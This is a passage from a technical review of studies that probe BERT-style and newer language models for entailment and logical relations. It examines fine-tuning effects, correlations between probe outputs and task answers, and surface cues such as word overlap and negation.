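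The alignment gains may overstate what the models learned about meaning. In the published examples, the matching phrase includes every word of the hypothesis for relational knowledge, and every word except the speaker's name for sentiment. A probe can therefore label nearly all of these words correctly by detecting which sentence they are in, and accuracy was higher on the hypothesis than on the premise. Training on sentence pairs could make the two sentences easier to tell apart, especially for RoBERTa, whose pretraining had no sentence-level task. Scores for the premise words alone, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much of the gain remains.

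### Entailment without NLI training

Because entailment is the training label in NLI, it is cleanest to look for it in models with no NLI training. *AnaLog* (Ryb, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) probed four such models using 24,000 premise-hypothesis pairs built from templates. The models were BERT, GPT-2, StructBERT (which had extra training on word and sentence order) and LUKE (designed to track named entities). For example, "Patricia is to the left of James and Mary" entails "Patricia is to the left of James" but not "Mary is to the left of James". Other hypotheses repeat none of the premise's content words, as in "Some man is to the right of some other person". A probe therefore cannot succeed by word overlap alone.

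The linear probes used the last-layer vector of a special token ([CLS] for BERT). As a baseline, Ryb and colleagues scrambled the words within each sentence, which makes the inference impossible but keeps the vocabulary. Probes on the scrambled pairs reached about 60%, and probes on the real pairs averaged about 20 points higher. Pretraining alone therefore seems to provide some information about entailment, even in BERT's [CLS] vector.

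The models differed in an important way that this average does not show. With GPT-2's vectors, the probe predicted entailment when the sentences shared words and non-entailment when they did not, which is the shortcut the dataset was meant to expose. BERT's probe did not show this pattern, but wording still affected its results. For example, it did significantly worse when "unless" began the sentence than when it came in the middle. The paper also describes BERT's results as significantly worse for "and" between whole sentences than between phrases, but a footnote gives p > 0.05 for all the relevant tests, so this difference is doubtful.

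Training and test pairs in AnaLog share the same templates and a small vocabulary. The scrambled baseline shows that the probe relies on word order, but not that it detects entailment in general. A pattern such as "the first name in the premise is also the first name in the hypothesis" also depends on word order, and could help the probe classify pairs from some of the templates.

### Which layers change

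In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared BERT-base with a version fine-tuned on MultiNLI. For each model, they calculated the similarity between each pair of 5,000 tokens, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Most of the change was in the top layers, and even at the second-to-last layer the correlation was 0.84. Accuracy on MultiNLI did not drop significantly as long as the last two layers could change during fine-tuning. The representations of MultiNLI pairs changed much more than those of Wikipedia sentences, so a before-and-after comparison can miss part of the effect if its probing sentences are unlike the training data.

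Fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI lowered the F1 scores of all eight edge probes, which test for properties such as parts of speech and grammatical dependencies, but only by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed could shift the scores by 0.7 points, so most of these losses are too small to interpret. Chen and Gao found gains of more than 10 points, but their alignment tasks require comparing two sentences, as NLI training does, whereas most of the eight properties concern a single sentence and BERT already encoded them well.

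Merchant and colleagues infer that most MultiNLI examples need only shallow processing, because a BERT model cut down to three layers performed comparably to the full one. However, they write in one caption that accuracy approaches the full model's level by layer 6. Other researchers had shown that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts and don't use grammatical information. The results from Merchant and colleagues suggest that such models still contain that information.

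### Why a probe's accuracy can shift for other reasons

A probe on the [CLS] vector can improve simply because fine-tuning has moved information into that vector. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* by training probes on both the first token's vector and the mean of all the token vectors. Their fine-tuning tasks included RTE, a small entailment dataset with about 2,500 training pairs, and one of their probes detected whether the two clauses of a sentence had been swapped.

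Training RoBERTa on RTE improved the first-token probe by an average of 3.27 points in layers 7 to 12, but the probe on the mean vector got slightly worse, by 0.48 points. BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative, showed no gain with either probe. Probably, RoBERTa's other tokens already carried information about how clauses fit together, and fine-tuning trained the first token to collect it, which pretraining had not done.

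Mosbach and colleagues found further evidence for this explanation when they fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the last three layers, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence. Attention changed much less when they fine-tuned the model using the mean vector instead. A higher [CLS] probe score after fine-tuning should therefore count as evidence of new information only if it also exceeds the score from a good summary of the pretrained model's vectors. Gawin used only [CLS] vectors, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.77 may partly reflect the same kind of relocation.

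Fine-tuning also changes the geometry of the vectors. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured the gaps between groups of examples with different labels. They found that fine-tuning widened the gaps even when a linear classifier could already separate the groups perfectly. To see how training on one task affects another, they probed BERT-base for the function of prepositions:

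| Fine-tuning task | Average change in distance to nearest other label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role (similar) | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech (opposing) | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech training lowered the probe's accuracy because it gives all prepositions the same label, which brings together examples that the probe has to distinguish. Zhou and Srikumar did not test NLI, but fine-tuning on it could have the same effect. In pairs like the one about the children, the label "entailment" covers both hypotheses with a narrower word after "not" and hypotheses with a broader word without "not". Fine-tuning may bring these two groups together, making the word relation harder to read from the later layers even as the model gets better at combining it with negation. So lower accuracy on an ingredient probe would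 not prove that the model had stopped computing the ingredient at an earlier layer.

They also found that, after fine-tuning, the arrangement of the labels in the training set was less similar to their arrangement in held-out examples. Probes should therefore be tested on sentences that were not used to train either the probe or the model.

### NLI in generative models

Researchers have only recently begun to probe for NLI in generative models, which answer prompts without a classification head. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, examined two small open models: Olmo 3 7B, trained almost entirely on English, and the multilingual Tiny Aya. It used SICK, an NLI dataset of 9,840 sentence pairs, and its translations into Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. A linear probe at each layer predicted the label from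 the vector of the prompt's last token.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. In English, the last-layer probe on Olmo reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.70 when Ramos Fernandez prompted the model for a label. The gap was wider in Japanese, at 0.82 against 0.17. For Tiny Aya in English, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66.

To calculate selectivity, Ramos Fernandez gave each noun a random label and each pair the label of its first noun. In the early layers, probes learned these random labels better than the real ones, so selectivity was negative. It became positive only around layers 10 to 12 and ended at 0.26 for Olmo in English and 0.14 in Japanese. In Tiny Aya, it settled at about 0.14 to 0.16 for all four languages.

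Ramos Fernandez concludes that both models encode entailment more reliably than they express it. However, the probes had learned SICK's labelling conventions from 4,439 pairs, whereas the models had to work from a prompt and produce a recognisable label. The probes may also have relied on word overlap, which a control based on the first noun cannot detect. In the English data, the two sentences share an average of 61% of their words in entailment pairs, 66% in contradiction pairs and 36% in neutral pairs.

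Some probes trained on one language also worked on another, particularly in the middle layers. This doesn't establish that they detected entailment itself, because neutral pairs have the lowest overlap in all four languages, so a probe for overlap could also transfer.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies, also found that probes could decode information that prompting did not always elicit. It cites earlier work showing that apparent differences between layers can be artefacts of token position and training, which is a reason for caution about locating entailment at a particular layer. Ramos Fernandez did not compare the models before and after NLI training, so the thesis shows only that a relation can be readable in such models, not what fine-tuning adds.

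### Causation

There is little evidence on how fine-tuning affects the encoding of causal relations. The closest before-and-after test is one of Merchant and colleagues' eight edge probes, which uses Tenney and colleagues' task of naming relations such as cause and effect. The probe's F1 was 79.5 on pretrained BERT, compared with about 59 on context-free word vectors, and fell by 0.75 points after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. That drop is about as large as the variation between fine-tuning runs. The score also combines causation with other relations, so the encoding of causation could have changed with little effect on the total.

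Gawin cites this study as showing that fine-tuning substantially improves BERT's representation of semantic relations, but the study's relation probe lost accuracy after all three fine-tuning tasks. Gawin's own data include 400 "causes" pairs, which Gawin groups with "used for" and "capable of" in the functional category. The F1 for this category rose from 0.84 to 0.94, but Gawin reports no separate score for "causes" and leaves causal relations to future work.

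## Correlations between probe outputs and task outputs

Researchers can check whether probe outputs correlate with task outputs to connect an encoded relation with a model's answers. Jo and colleagues did this with LogBERT and found correlations that mostly match common sense about arguments. However, a model that doesn't use logical relations could produce similar correlations, and the study's design makes this hard to rule out.

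### LogBERT's training and scores

The arguments come from Kialo, a debating website where users post statements about a claim and mark each one as supporting or attacking it. Jo and colleagues added neutral pairs by matching random statements from the same topic. They also separated normative claims, which recommend something ("Humans should stop eating animal meat"), from non-normative ones ("Vegan diets are healthy").

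LogBERT's training had two stages. In the first, Jo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven "logic tasks", each with its own small classification layer. One task was NLI, mostly with examples from MultiNLI. Another was to judge the sentiment that one text expresses towards another, and a third was to judge whether one event causes another, obstructs it or does neither. The other four dealt with norms and consequences, for example whether a statement describes a good or a bad outcome. In the second stage, they added a layer to classify support, attack and neutral, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 arguments.

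On normative arguments, LogBERT reached an average F1 of 74.3, compared with 73.3 for a BERT model that skipped the first stage. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). LogBERT's F1 was 3.1 points higher for support and 1.0 higher for attack, but 1.0 lower for neutral. On non-normative arguments, LogBERT averaged 80.2 and the BERT model 79.2.

### The correlations

The layers for the logic tasks played no part in the second stage, but they were still available afterwards. Jo and colleagues ran them alongside the argument layer, so that each argument received probabilities for entailment, "cause" and so on as well as for support, attack and neutral. Strictly speaking, these layers are not probes, because they were trained together with the model and not on its frozen vectors. They serve the same purpose here. For each pair of outputs, the paper gives the Pearson correlation:

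r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

For example, xᵢ may be the entailment probability for argument i and yᵢ its support probability, with x̄ and ȳ as the averages. The correlation is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if the two outputs have no linear relationship.

Jo and colleagues used only "difficult" arguments, which BERT had labelled wrongly and LogBERT correctly. They reasoned that if the logic training was behind these corrections, LogBERT's answers should correlate with its outputs on the logic tasks. Jo (2021), in *Toward Computational Argumentation with Reasoning and Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, lists the coefficients:

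| Argument output | Logic output | Normative arguments | Non-normative arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Entailment | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Support | Contradiction | −0.59 | −0.49 |
| Support | Positive sentiment | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Support | "Cause" | 0.51 | – |
| Support | "Backing" | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Attack | Entailment | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Attack | Contradiction | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Attack | Negative sentiment | 0.29 | 0.45 |
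| Attack | "Obstruct" | 0.56 | – |
| Attack | "Backing" | −0.32 | 0.32 |

"Backing" combines the outputs on norms and consequences. It is high when, for example, a statement describes a good consequence of what the claim recommends. The table has no causal coefficients for non-normative arguments because Jo and colleagues dropped the causality task for them after finding that it consistently lowered accuracy.

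The strongest correlation is between attack and contradiction (0.68), so a linear fit on the contradiction probabilities would account for 46% of the variance in the attack probabilities. In normative arguments, support correlates more strongly with contradiction (−0.59) than with entailment (0.48). This makes sense because, as Jo notes, support is a looser relation than entailment. Many supporting statements don't entail the claim, but few contradict it.

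The coefficients for "backing" in non-normative arguments have the wrong sign. A statement that backs a claim should support it, yet a higher backing probability is associated with attack. Jo and colleagues suggest this is because most non-normative claims don't have the form the task was designed for. The analysis included only arguments that LogBERT labelled correctly, so its answers can't come from applying the rule "backing means support" to this probe output.

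Jo and colleagues caution that LogBERT "does not necessarily derive argumentative relations from the logic rules" and call the model a black box. But they also say that LogBERT uses the correlations and that its predictive power comes from them, which is a causal claim the analysis cannot establish.

### A system that derives its labels from rules

The paper's other system does derive its labels from written rules. It uses probabilistic soft logic (PSL), in which statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Two of its rules, with S for the statement and C for the claim, are:

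FactContradict(S, C) → Attack(S, C)

Cause(C, S) → Support(S, C)

The second rule applies when the statement reports an effect that the claim would explain. For example, news that a gallery has lost half its paintings in a month supports the claim that it is about to close.

PSL looks for the support, attack and neutral scores that violate the rules as little as possible. According to the definitions in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), the violation of a rule with one condition is

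max(0, condition − conclusion)

so a rule is fully satisfied when its conclusion is at least as true as its condition. Separately fine-tuned BERT models supply the values of the conditions. Suppose that for the gallery they give 0.7 to the causal relation and, mistakenly, 0.2 to contradiction. The rules then call for a support score of at least 0.7 and an attack score of at least 0.2. A default rule with a low weight pulls the neutral score towards 1, and the three scores must add up to 1. With a weight of 1 for each of the two rules and 0.2 for the default, the best solution is 0.7 for support, 0.2 for attack and 0.1 for neutral. If the causal probability were only 0.1, the neutral score would be 0.7 and the label would change.

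Rules can also have two conditions, such as the rule that treats an attack on an attack as support. If S attacks an intermediate statement to degree 0.9, and that statement attacks C to degree 0.8, then S should support C to at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

With its thirteen basic rules, PSL reached an F1 of 52.1 on the normative arguments, compared with 36.7 for a baseline that used only entailment and contradiction, and 32.6 for random guessing. Dropping the two rules about sentiment raised the score to 57.5, and adding the rules with two conditions raised it to 57.7. LogBERT scored 74.3, but it learned from labelled arguments and PSL did not, so the gap doesn't show how much performance is lost by following rules. PSL also derives only the last step, and inputs such as the probability that a closure would cause the loss of paintings still come from a BERT model that nobody has explained.

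The rules have exceptions. Of the non-normative arguments that users had marked as attacks, Jo examined the 20 to which the entailment rule nevertheless gave the most weight. In 12 of them, the statement conceded the claim, elaborated on it or narrowed its scope. For example, one attacking statement granted the claim that gender equality does not necessarily make a film good, but added that a lack of equality can clearly harm a film. A model that labels this pair correctly cannot be applying the entailment rule alone.

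### Two outputs from one vector

LogBERT's entailment layer and its argument layer both take the [CLS] vector as input, and neither receives the other's output. Jo and colleagues could have deleted the entailment layer after the first stage without changing any support or attack label. If LogBERT uses entailment, it must do so through information in the [CLS] vector or in earlier representations, and the correlation is only indirect evidence that it does.

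The two layers' outputs can correlate even if the layers use different parts of the vector. Suppose one number in the vector encodes entailment and another encodes a friendly tone, and the entailment layer uses only the first while the argument layer uses only the second. If statements that entail a claim also tend to be friendly, predicted entailment will correlate with predicted support.

Both layers might also respond to the same surface cue, such as a negating word. Let z be the strength of the cue, x the contradiction output and y the attack output, all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that

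x = 0.8z + 0.6e₁

y = 0.8z + 0.6e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are random influences with a variance of 1, independent of the cue and of each other. The correlation between x and y is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which happens to be the coefficient for contradiction and attack in non-normative arguments. The partial correlation measures what remains of it once we account for the cue:

r(x,y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)) = (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = 0

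In this example the cue explains the entire correlation. The calculation is less conclusive with real data because researchers can only measure a cue imperfectly, for instance by counting words from a list. If their measure correlates with the true cue at 0.9, it correlates with each output at 0.72, and the partial correlation is 0.25. This remaining correlation could easily be mistaken for a direct link between contradiction and attack.

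Better measurement also wouldn't show whether z is a surface cue. The equations also allow z to be the contradiction itself, as encoded in the vector and read by both layers. In that case the correlation would still be 0.64 and the partial correlation zero, but the model would be using the relation. As with probes, the remedy is to use arguments in which the cue doesn't match the relation, such as a statement full of negations that doesn't contradict the claim.

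The order of training makes the correlations even harder to interpret. The first stage trained the vector to encode entailment and causation, so their presence there isn't evidence of what a model learns from arguments alone. The second stage then changed the vector without retraining the logic layers. As it pushed supporting and attacking statements apart, it may have moved them along directions that the entailment layer uses. The "entailment" probability would then partly reflect LogBERT's prediction of support or attack, and correlate with support for that reason. Testing the logic layers on MultiNLI after the second stage would show whether they still detect entailment, but the paper reports no such test.

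The "obstruct" output is open to doubt even without this shift. Of its 19,120 training examples, 18,978 came from WIQA, a collection of texts about scientific processes. A BERT model that Jo and colleagues trained separately on causality scored an F1 of 88.2 on WIQA but only 46.1 on a set of news articles. In a debate about eating meat, a high "obstruct" probability may reflect a general sense of opposition.

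### How the selection of arguments affects the correlations

LogBERT labelled all the selected arguments correctly, so its support probability is high for the arguments that users marked as support and lower for the rest. Because this probability closely follows the users' labels, anything else that follows those labels will correlate with the probability too.

Suppose that support and attack are equally common, that a logic output points to the correct label in 70% of arguments and the model's answer is correct in 80%, and that their errors are independent. If we score support as +1 and attack as −1, the correlation between the logic output and the answer over all arguments is (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. If we keep only the arguments that the model got right, its answer always matches the correct label and the correlation rises to 0.40. The logic output could come from a different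 network, since the calculation assumes no link between the two apart from the label.

Sentiment shows how large this effect could be. Jo and colleagues annotated 962 arguments by hand and found that 62% of supporting statements gave a positive justification, while 68% of attacking statements gave a negative one. The association is highly significant (χ² = 87) and corresponds to a correlation of √(87/962) ≈ 0.30. If one system identified support perfectly and another identified sentiment perfectly, their outputs would correlate at about 0.30 on these arguments, even if the systems had nothing in common. Several of LogBERT's coefficients are of similar size, though its sentiment task is somewhat different, so 0.30 can't be subtracted from them as a baseline.

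Requiring that BERT got the arguments wrong was meant to isolate the effect of the logic training. It does so poorly, because any two fine-tuned models make somewhat different mistakes, even if they differ only in their random seed. LogBERT's accuracy on normative arguments was 80.0% and BERT's was 79.5%, a difference of about 140 of the 28,474 test arguments. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the arguments, LogBERT would have corrected about 1,495 of BERT's errors and made about 1,350 errors that BERT avoided. Most of the "difficult" arguments could then reflect ordinary variation between models.

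The arguments that BERT got right and LogBERT got wrong would be an obvious comparison. If LogBERT bases its answers on entailment, its wrong answers should often come with wrong entailment judgements, so support should correlate with entailment on these arguments too. If the correlation exists only because both outputs tend to match the correct label, it should disappear or reverse when LogBERT's answer is wrong. A positive correlation here could still be due to a shared cue, but the selection of correct answers could not fully explain it.

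### The case for taking the correlations seriously

Despite these problems, the correlations provide some evidence. In normative arguments, support correlated with entailment, positive sentiment, "cause" and "backing", and attack with their opposites, as expected from the rules. The correlations could have contradicted the rules, as those for "backing" did in non-normative arguments. The results that fit aren't all independent, because the probabilities within each task add up to 1, so some must fall as others rise. But entailment, sentiment and causation are different tasks with different training data, and all three fit the expected pattern.

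The accuracy gain and the ablations add to this evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove one component and measure how much the results worsen. When Jo and colleagues removed logic tasks from LogBERT's first stage one at a time, they found that entailment contributed the most, followed by sentiment. Learning about entailment seems to have helped LogBERT classify arguments, as one would expect if the model used the relation.

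But removing a training task differs from removing a relation from the finished model. The entailment task included about 412,000 MultiNLI pairs, and practice at comparing two texts might help with arguments even if the model doesn't use entailment. A fairer comparison would replace MultiNLI with an equally large set of sentence pairs labelled for something unrelated to logic. Jo and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the tasks on norms contributed the least for normative arguments: three of the four take a single statement as input, unlike the argument task.

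The ablations of the PSL system gave almost the opposite ranking. Removing the rules about norms and consequences lowered its F1 on normative arguments from 52.1 to 49.4, the largest drop, while removing the rules about factual consistency raised it slightly, to 52.4. If LogBERT had learned something like these rules, the same relations should have mattered most in both systems. The comparison is rough, since the LogBERT ablations remove training data and the PSL ablations remove rules, but it fits the view that LogBERT's gain came from generally better representations.

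Another model in the paper received the values of the rule conditions, such as the probability of entailment, as extra inputs. Its F1 was 72.7, slightly below plain BERT's 73.3. Jo and colleagues suspect that the values were too inaccurate to be useful. The published correlations are with the logic outputs, but the benefit of LogBERT's first stage does not seem to come from those outputs themselves.

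Jo also used LogBERT to find sentences on the web that refute a given statement. For statements from Kialo, it reached an F1 of 62.9, compared with 57.5 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on NLI. For statements from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that was not part of LogBERT's argument training, the scores were much closer, at 56.1 and 54.9. This suggests part of the advantage came from familiarity with Kialo. The test also didn't include a plain BERT model trained on the same arguments, so we can't tell what the logic tasks contributed.

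Another way to connect encoding with answers is to check whether probes work better on the inputs that a model gets right. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, did this for native language identification, which they abbreviate as "NLI", the same abbreviation used for natural language inference. They fine-tuned ten BERT models, each to tell from a single English sentence whether its writer's native language was Italian or one particular other language. Their probes predicted 68 grammatical and stylistic properties, such as sentence length and the share of verbs, from the [CLS] vector.

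For more than half of the properties, probe errors differed significantly between the sentences BERT classified correctly and those it misclassified. For most of these properties, the errors were smaller on the correctly classified sentences. Miaschi and colleagues conclude that the linguistic knowledge encoded in BERT helps it solve the task.

The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the same difference appeared, even more strongly, in probes of BERT before fine-tuning. The model had not yet learned the task, so the difference can't reflect how it solves the task. More likely, some sentences are easier both to probe and to classify. Correctly classified sentences were 3 to 9 tokens longer on average, and many of the 68 properties are proportions, which vary less in long sentences. One adverb makes up 20% of a five-word sentence but only 4% of a 25-word one, so squared errors tend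 to be smaller in longer sentences.

Miaschi and colleagues checked for an effect of length by predicting the properties from length alone. The predictions were slightly better for the incorrectly classified sentences. For Arabic and Italian, for example, the average rank correlation was 0.248 for incorrectly classified sentences and 0.226 for correctly classified ones. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the errors, so this check does not rule out the problem with proportions. Comparing correctly and incorrectly classified sentences of the same length would be more convincing.

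### Probing a model trained only on arguments

Jo and colleagues suggest that future work probe a fine-tuned BERT "to see if it naturally learns logical mechanisms". The model would learn to label arguments without training on the logic tasks, so any improvement in its encoding of entailment or causation would have to come from the arguments. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is perhaps Gawin's comparison of BERT before and after fine-tuning, but that model was trained on the same relations that were probed.

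The experiment would start with a BERT model fine-tuned only on the Kialo arguments. Researchers would freeze it and train probes for entailment, contradiction and causation on existing datasets such as MultiNLI. They would do the same with pretrained BERT and compare the probes' accuracy on new pairs. Two further models would help to interpret the difference:

- A BERT model fine-tuned on similar pairs of texts to answer an unrelated question, such as whether both come from the same discussion. If its probes improve just as much, the support and attack labels are not responsible.
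- The model from the end of LogBERT's first stage, which had explicit training on entailment and causation. If the probes don't improve even there, they are too insensitive to detect what the experiment is looking for.

Each model would need several training runs because probe scores vary with the random seed. The probes should use the average of all the token vectors as well as the [CLS] vector, so that information fine-tuning only moved into [CLS] isn't mistaken for new information.

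Next, the researchers would correlate the probe outputs with the model's answers on all the test arguments, including those the model got wrong. They should calculate the correlations separately for supporting, attacking and neutral arguments, so that the label alone doesn't create a correlation. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 80%, the correlation within each group would be zero. Partial correlations could then account for cues like negating words, word overlap and sentiment, as far as these can be measured.

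A separate NLI model would provide a useful baseline. Suppose the probe's entailment output correlates with support at 0.45, and so does the output of an NLI model that shares no weights with the argument model. Then the correlation probably reflects how arguments are written rather than anything specific to the argument model's processing. A clearly higher correlation for the probe would show that its output and the model's answer have something else in common, but that could still be a shared cue or an error that occurs in both because they are computed from the same vector.

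The most informative arguments would be those in which the logical relation does not match the label. The statement about gender equality in films includes the claim but attacks it, while news of record revenue supports a prediction about Walmart's stock price without entailing it. With enough arguments of both kinds, researchers could see whether the model's answers match the probe's entailment output or the human labels. If they match the labels, the model may still use entailment, but it must combine it with other information, such as whether the statement later qualifies a concession.

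People would have to check the labels in such a set by hand, because labelling errors would be especially common among examples chosen because the relation and the label seem to disagree. Jo looked at the 20 arguments with the highest contradiction scores among those that Kialo users had marked as support, and judged that 8 were really attacks. Users had since relabelled some of them. Even with clean labels, an intervention would still be needed to test whether the model uses the relation.

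Newer models are far better at classifying arguments. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 78.0% of arguments correctly on the UKP benchmark, and cites an earlier result of around 58% for BERT. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5.2 because its weights are not public, but the study also tested Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights are. Probing these two models would show whether probe outputs for entailment and causation correlate with a capable classifier's answers. It would not show where the models learned these relations, because their training text contains both arguments and explanations of logic. BERT is better for testing what a model can learn from argument labels alone, since researchers can compare it before and after fine-tuning on them.

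## Surface cues that imitate a logical relation

As the earlier calculation showed, LogBERT's contradiction and attack outputs could correlate just because both respond to a surface cue such as a negating word. This could easily happen if both sets of training data share a pattern. For example, the people who wrote MultiNLI's contradictions may often have just added "not", and Kialo users may often attack claims the same way. Jo and colleagues recognize this problem in argument classifiers. They cite evidence that these classifiers rely on negating words, discourse markers and sentiment, and present their logical rules as an alternative. But the data used to train their entailment layer contain cues too.

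A probe can rely on a surface cue even when the vectors also encode the relation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) showed this with small networks that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. The researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' representations to predict a label related to both features. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easier one. A probe for entailment may likewise rely on word overlap even if the same vector also encodes entailment more weakly.

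### Labels without premises

Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot detect it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a classifier on each of ten NLI datasets. In six of them it clearly beat the strategy of always giving the most common label. These are four of the ten, with accuracies in per cent:

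| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote one for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote one for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from annotations of events | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SICK | Rules changed existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |

On SPR, which asks for example whether someone was aware of an event, the classifier even beat the best published system, at 80.6%.

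Poliak and colleagues looked for "give-away" words by calculating how often each word w occurs with each label l:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If "sleeping" occurs in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them are contradictions, its p for contradiction is 0.8. This pattern could easily arise in SNLI, because saying that people are asleep is a quick way to contradict a caption about what they are doing. A high p is informative only for fairly common words, since a word that occurs once always has a p of 1 for some label.

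A probe that predicts SNLI labels with 69% accuracy may therefore not have found any relation between the two sentences. It needs to beat a hypothesis-only classifier, not just the 33% expected from guessing. But a model that receives both sentences might still compare them, even when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label.

Having a language model write new test items does not remove the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of new SNLI items and 88% of items written by GPT-4.

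To see whether newer models still benefit from such cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Every system that answered without first writing out its reasoning kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, kept 63% on MultiNLI and 29% on ANLI.

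The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested them on 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. Deleting function words, which include many of the cues, reversed this advantage. This is good evidence that the cues help the models, but it doesn't show how much they matter when the whole text is available. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares of its performance on MultiNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%). This result comes from only 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias that the study applied to most of the other language models.

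### Balancing a cue in arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task closer to LogBERT's. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants (assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim). In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

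The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, only three points below people without training in the task. But BERT reached 71% when it received only the warrants, even though there is no logical basis for choosing between them without the argument. One cue was the word "not", which occurred in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the items. That warrant was correct 61% of the time. Choosing it in those items and guessing in the rest would give 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%. In the test portion alone, this strategy would give only about 52%, so BERT must have combined "not" with other cues. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

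They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item in which the claim is negated and the other warrant is correct. For example, if Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so a model can't tell from its wording alone whether it is correct. BERT, still trained on the original items, averaged 50% accuracy and never exceeded 53%.

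Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned "nothing about argument comprehension", but their result does not support so strong a claim. A model that understood how reasons and warrants fit together but ignored "not" in the claim would choose the same warrant in both copies and also score exactly 50%. This is realistic because Geiger and colleagues' SNLI model almost never took negation into account. The balanced test does show that BERT could not judge the whole argument. Few scores on this test are available for recent models.

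### Word overlap and HANS

Hypothesis-only classifiers cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that NLI models label a pair "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Their test set, HANS, targets this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

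| The premise supposedly entails | Example where this fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
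| Any complete grammatical part of it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

The BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it almost always answered "entailment". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

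Training on MultiNLI does little to stop a model from relying on the heuristics. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the broadest one, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these pairs correctly by learning a second surface cue, that such a mismatch means contradiction.

HANS also shows how an encoded property can fail to affect an answer. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object trade places, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet the pretrained model does well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning destroyed this ability. Merchant and colleagues later measured small losses with grammatical probes, which supports this view. Most likely, the model still encoded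 who saw whom but had not learned that this matters for entailment.

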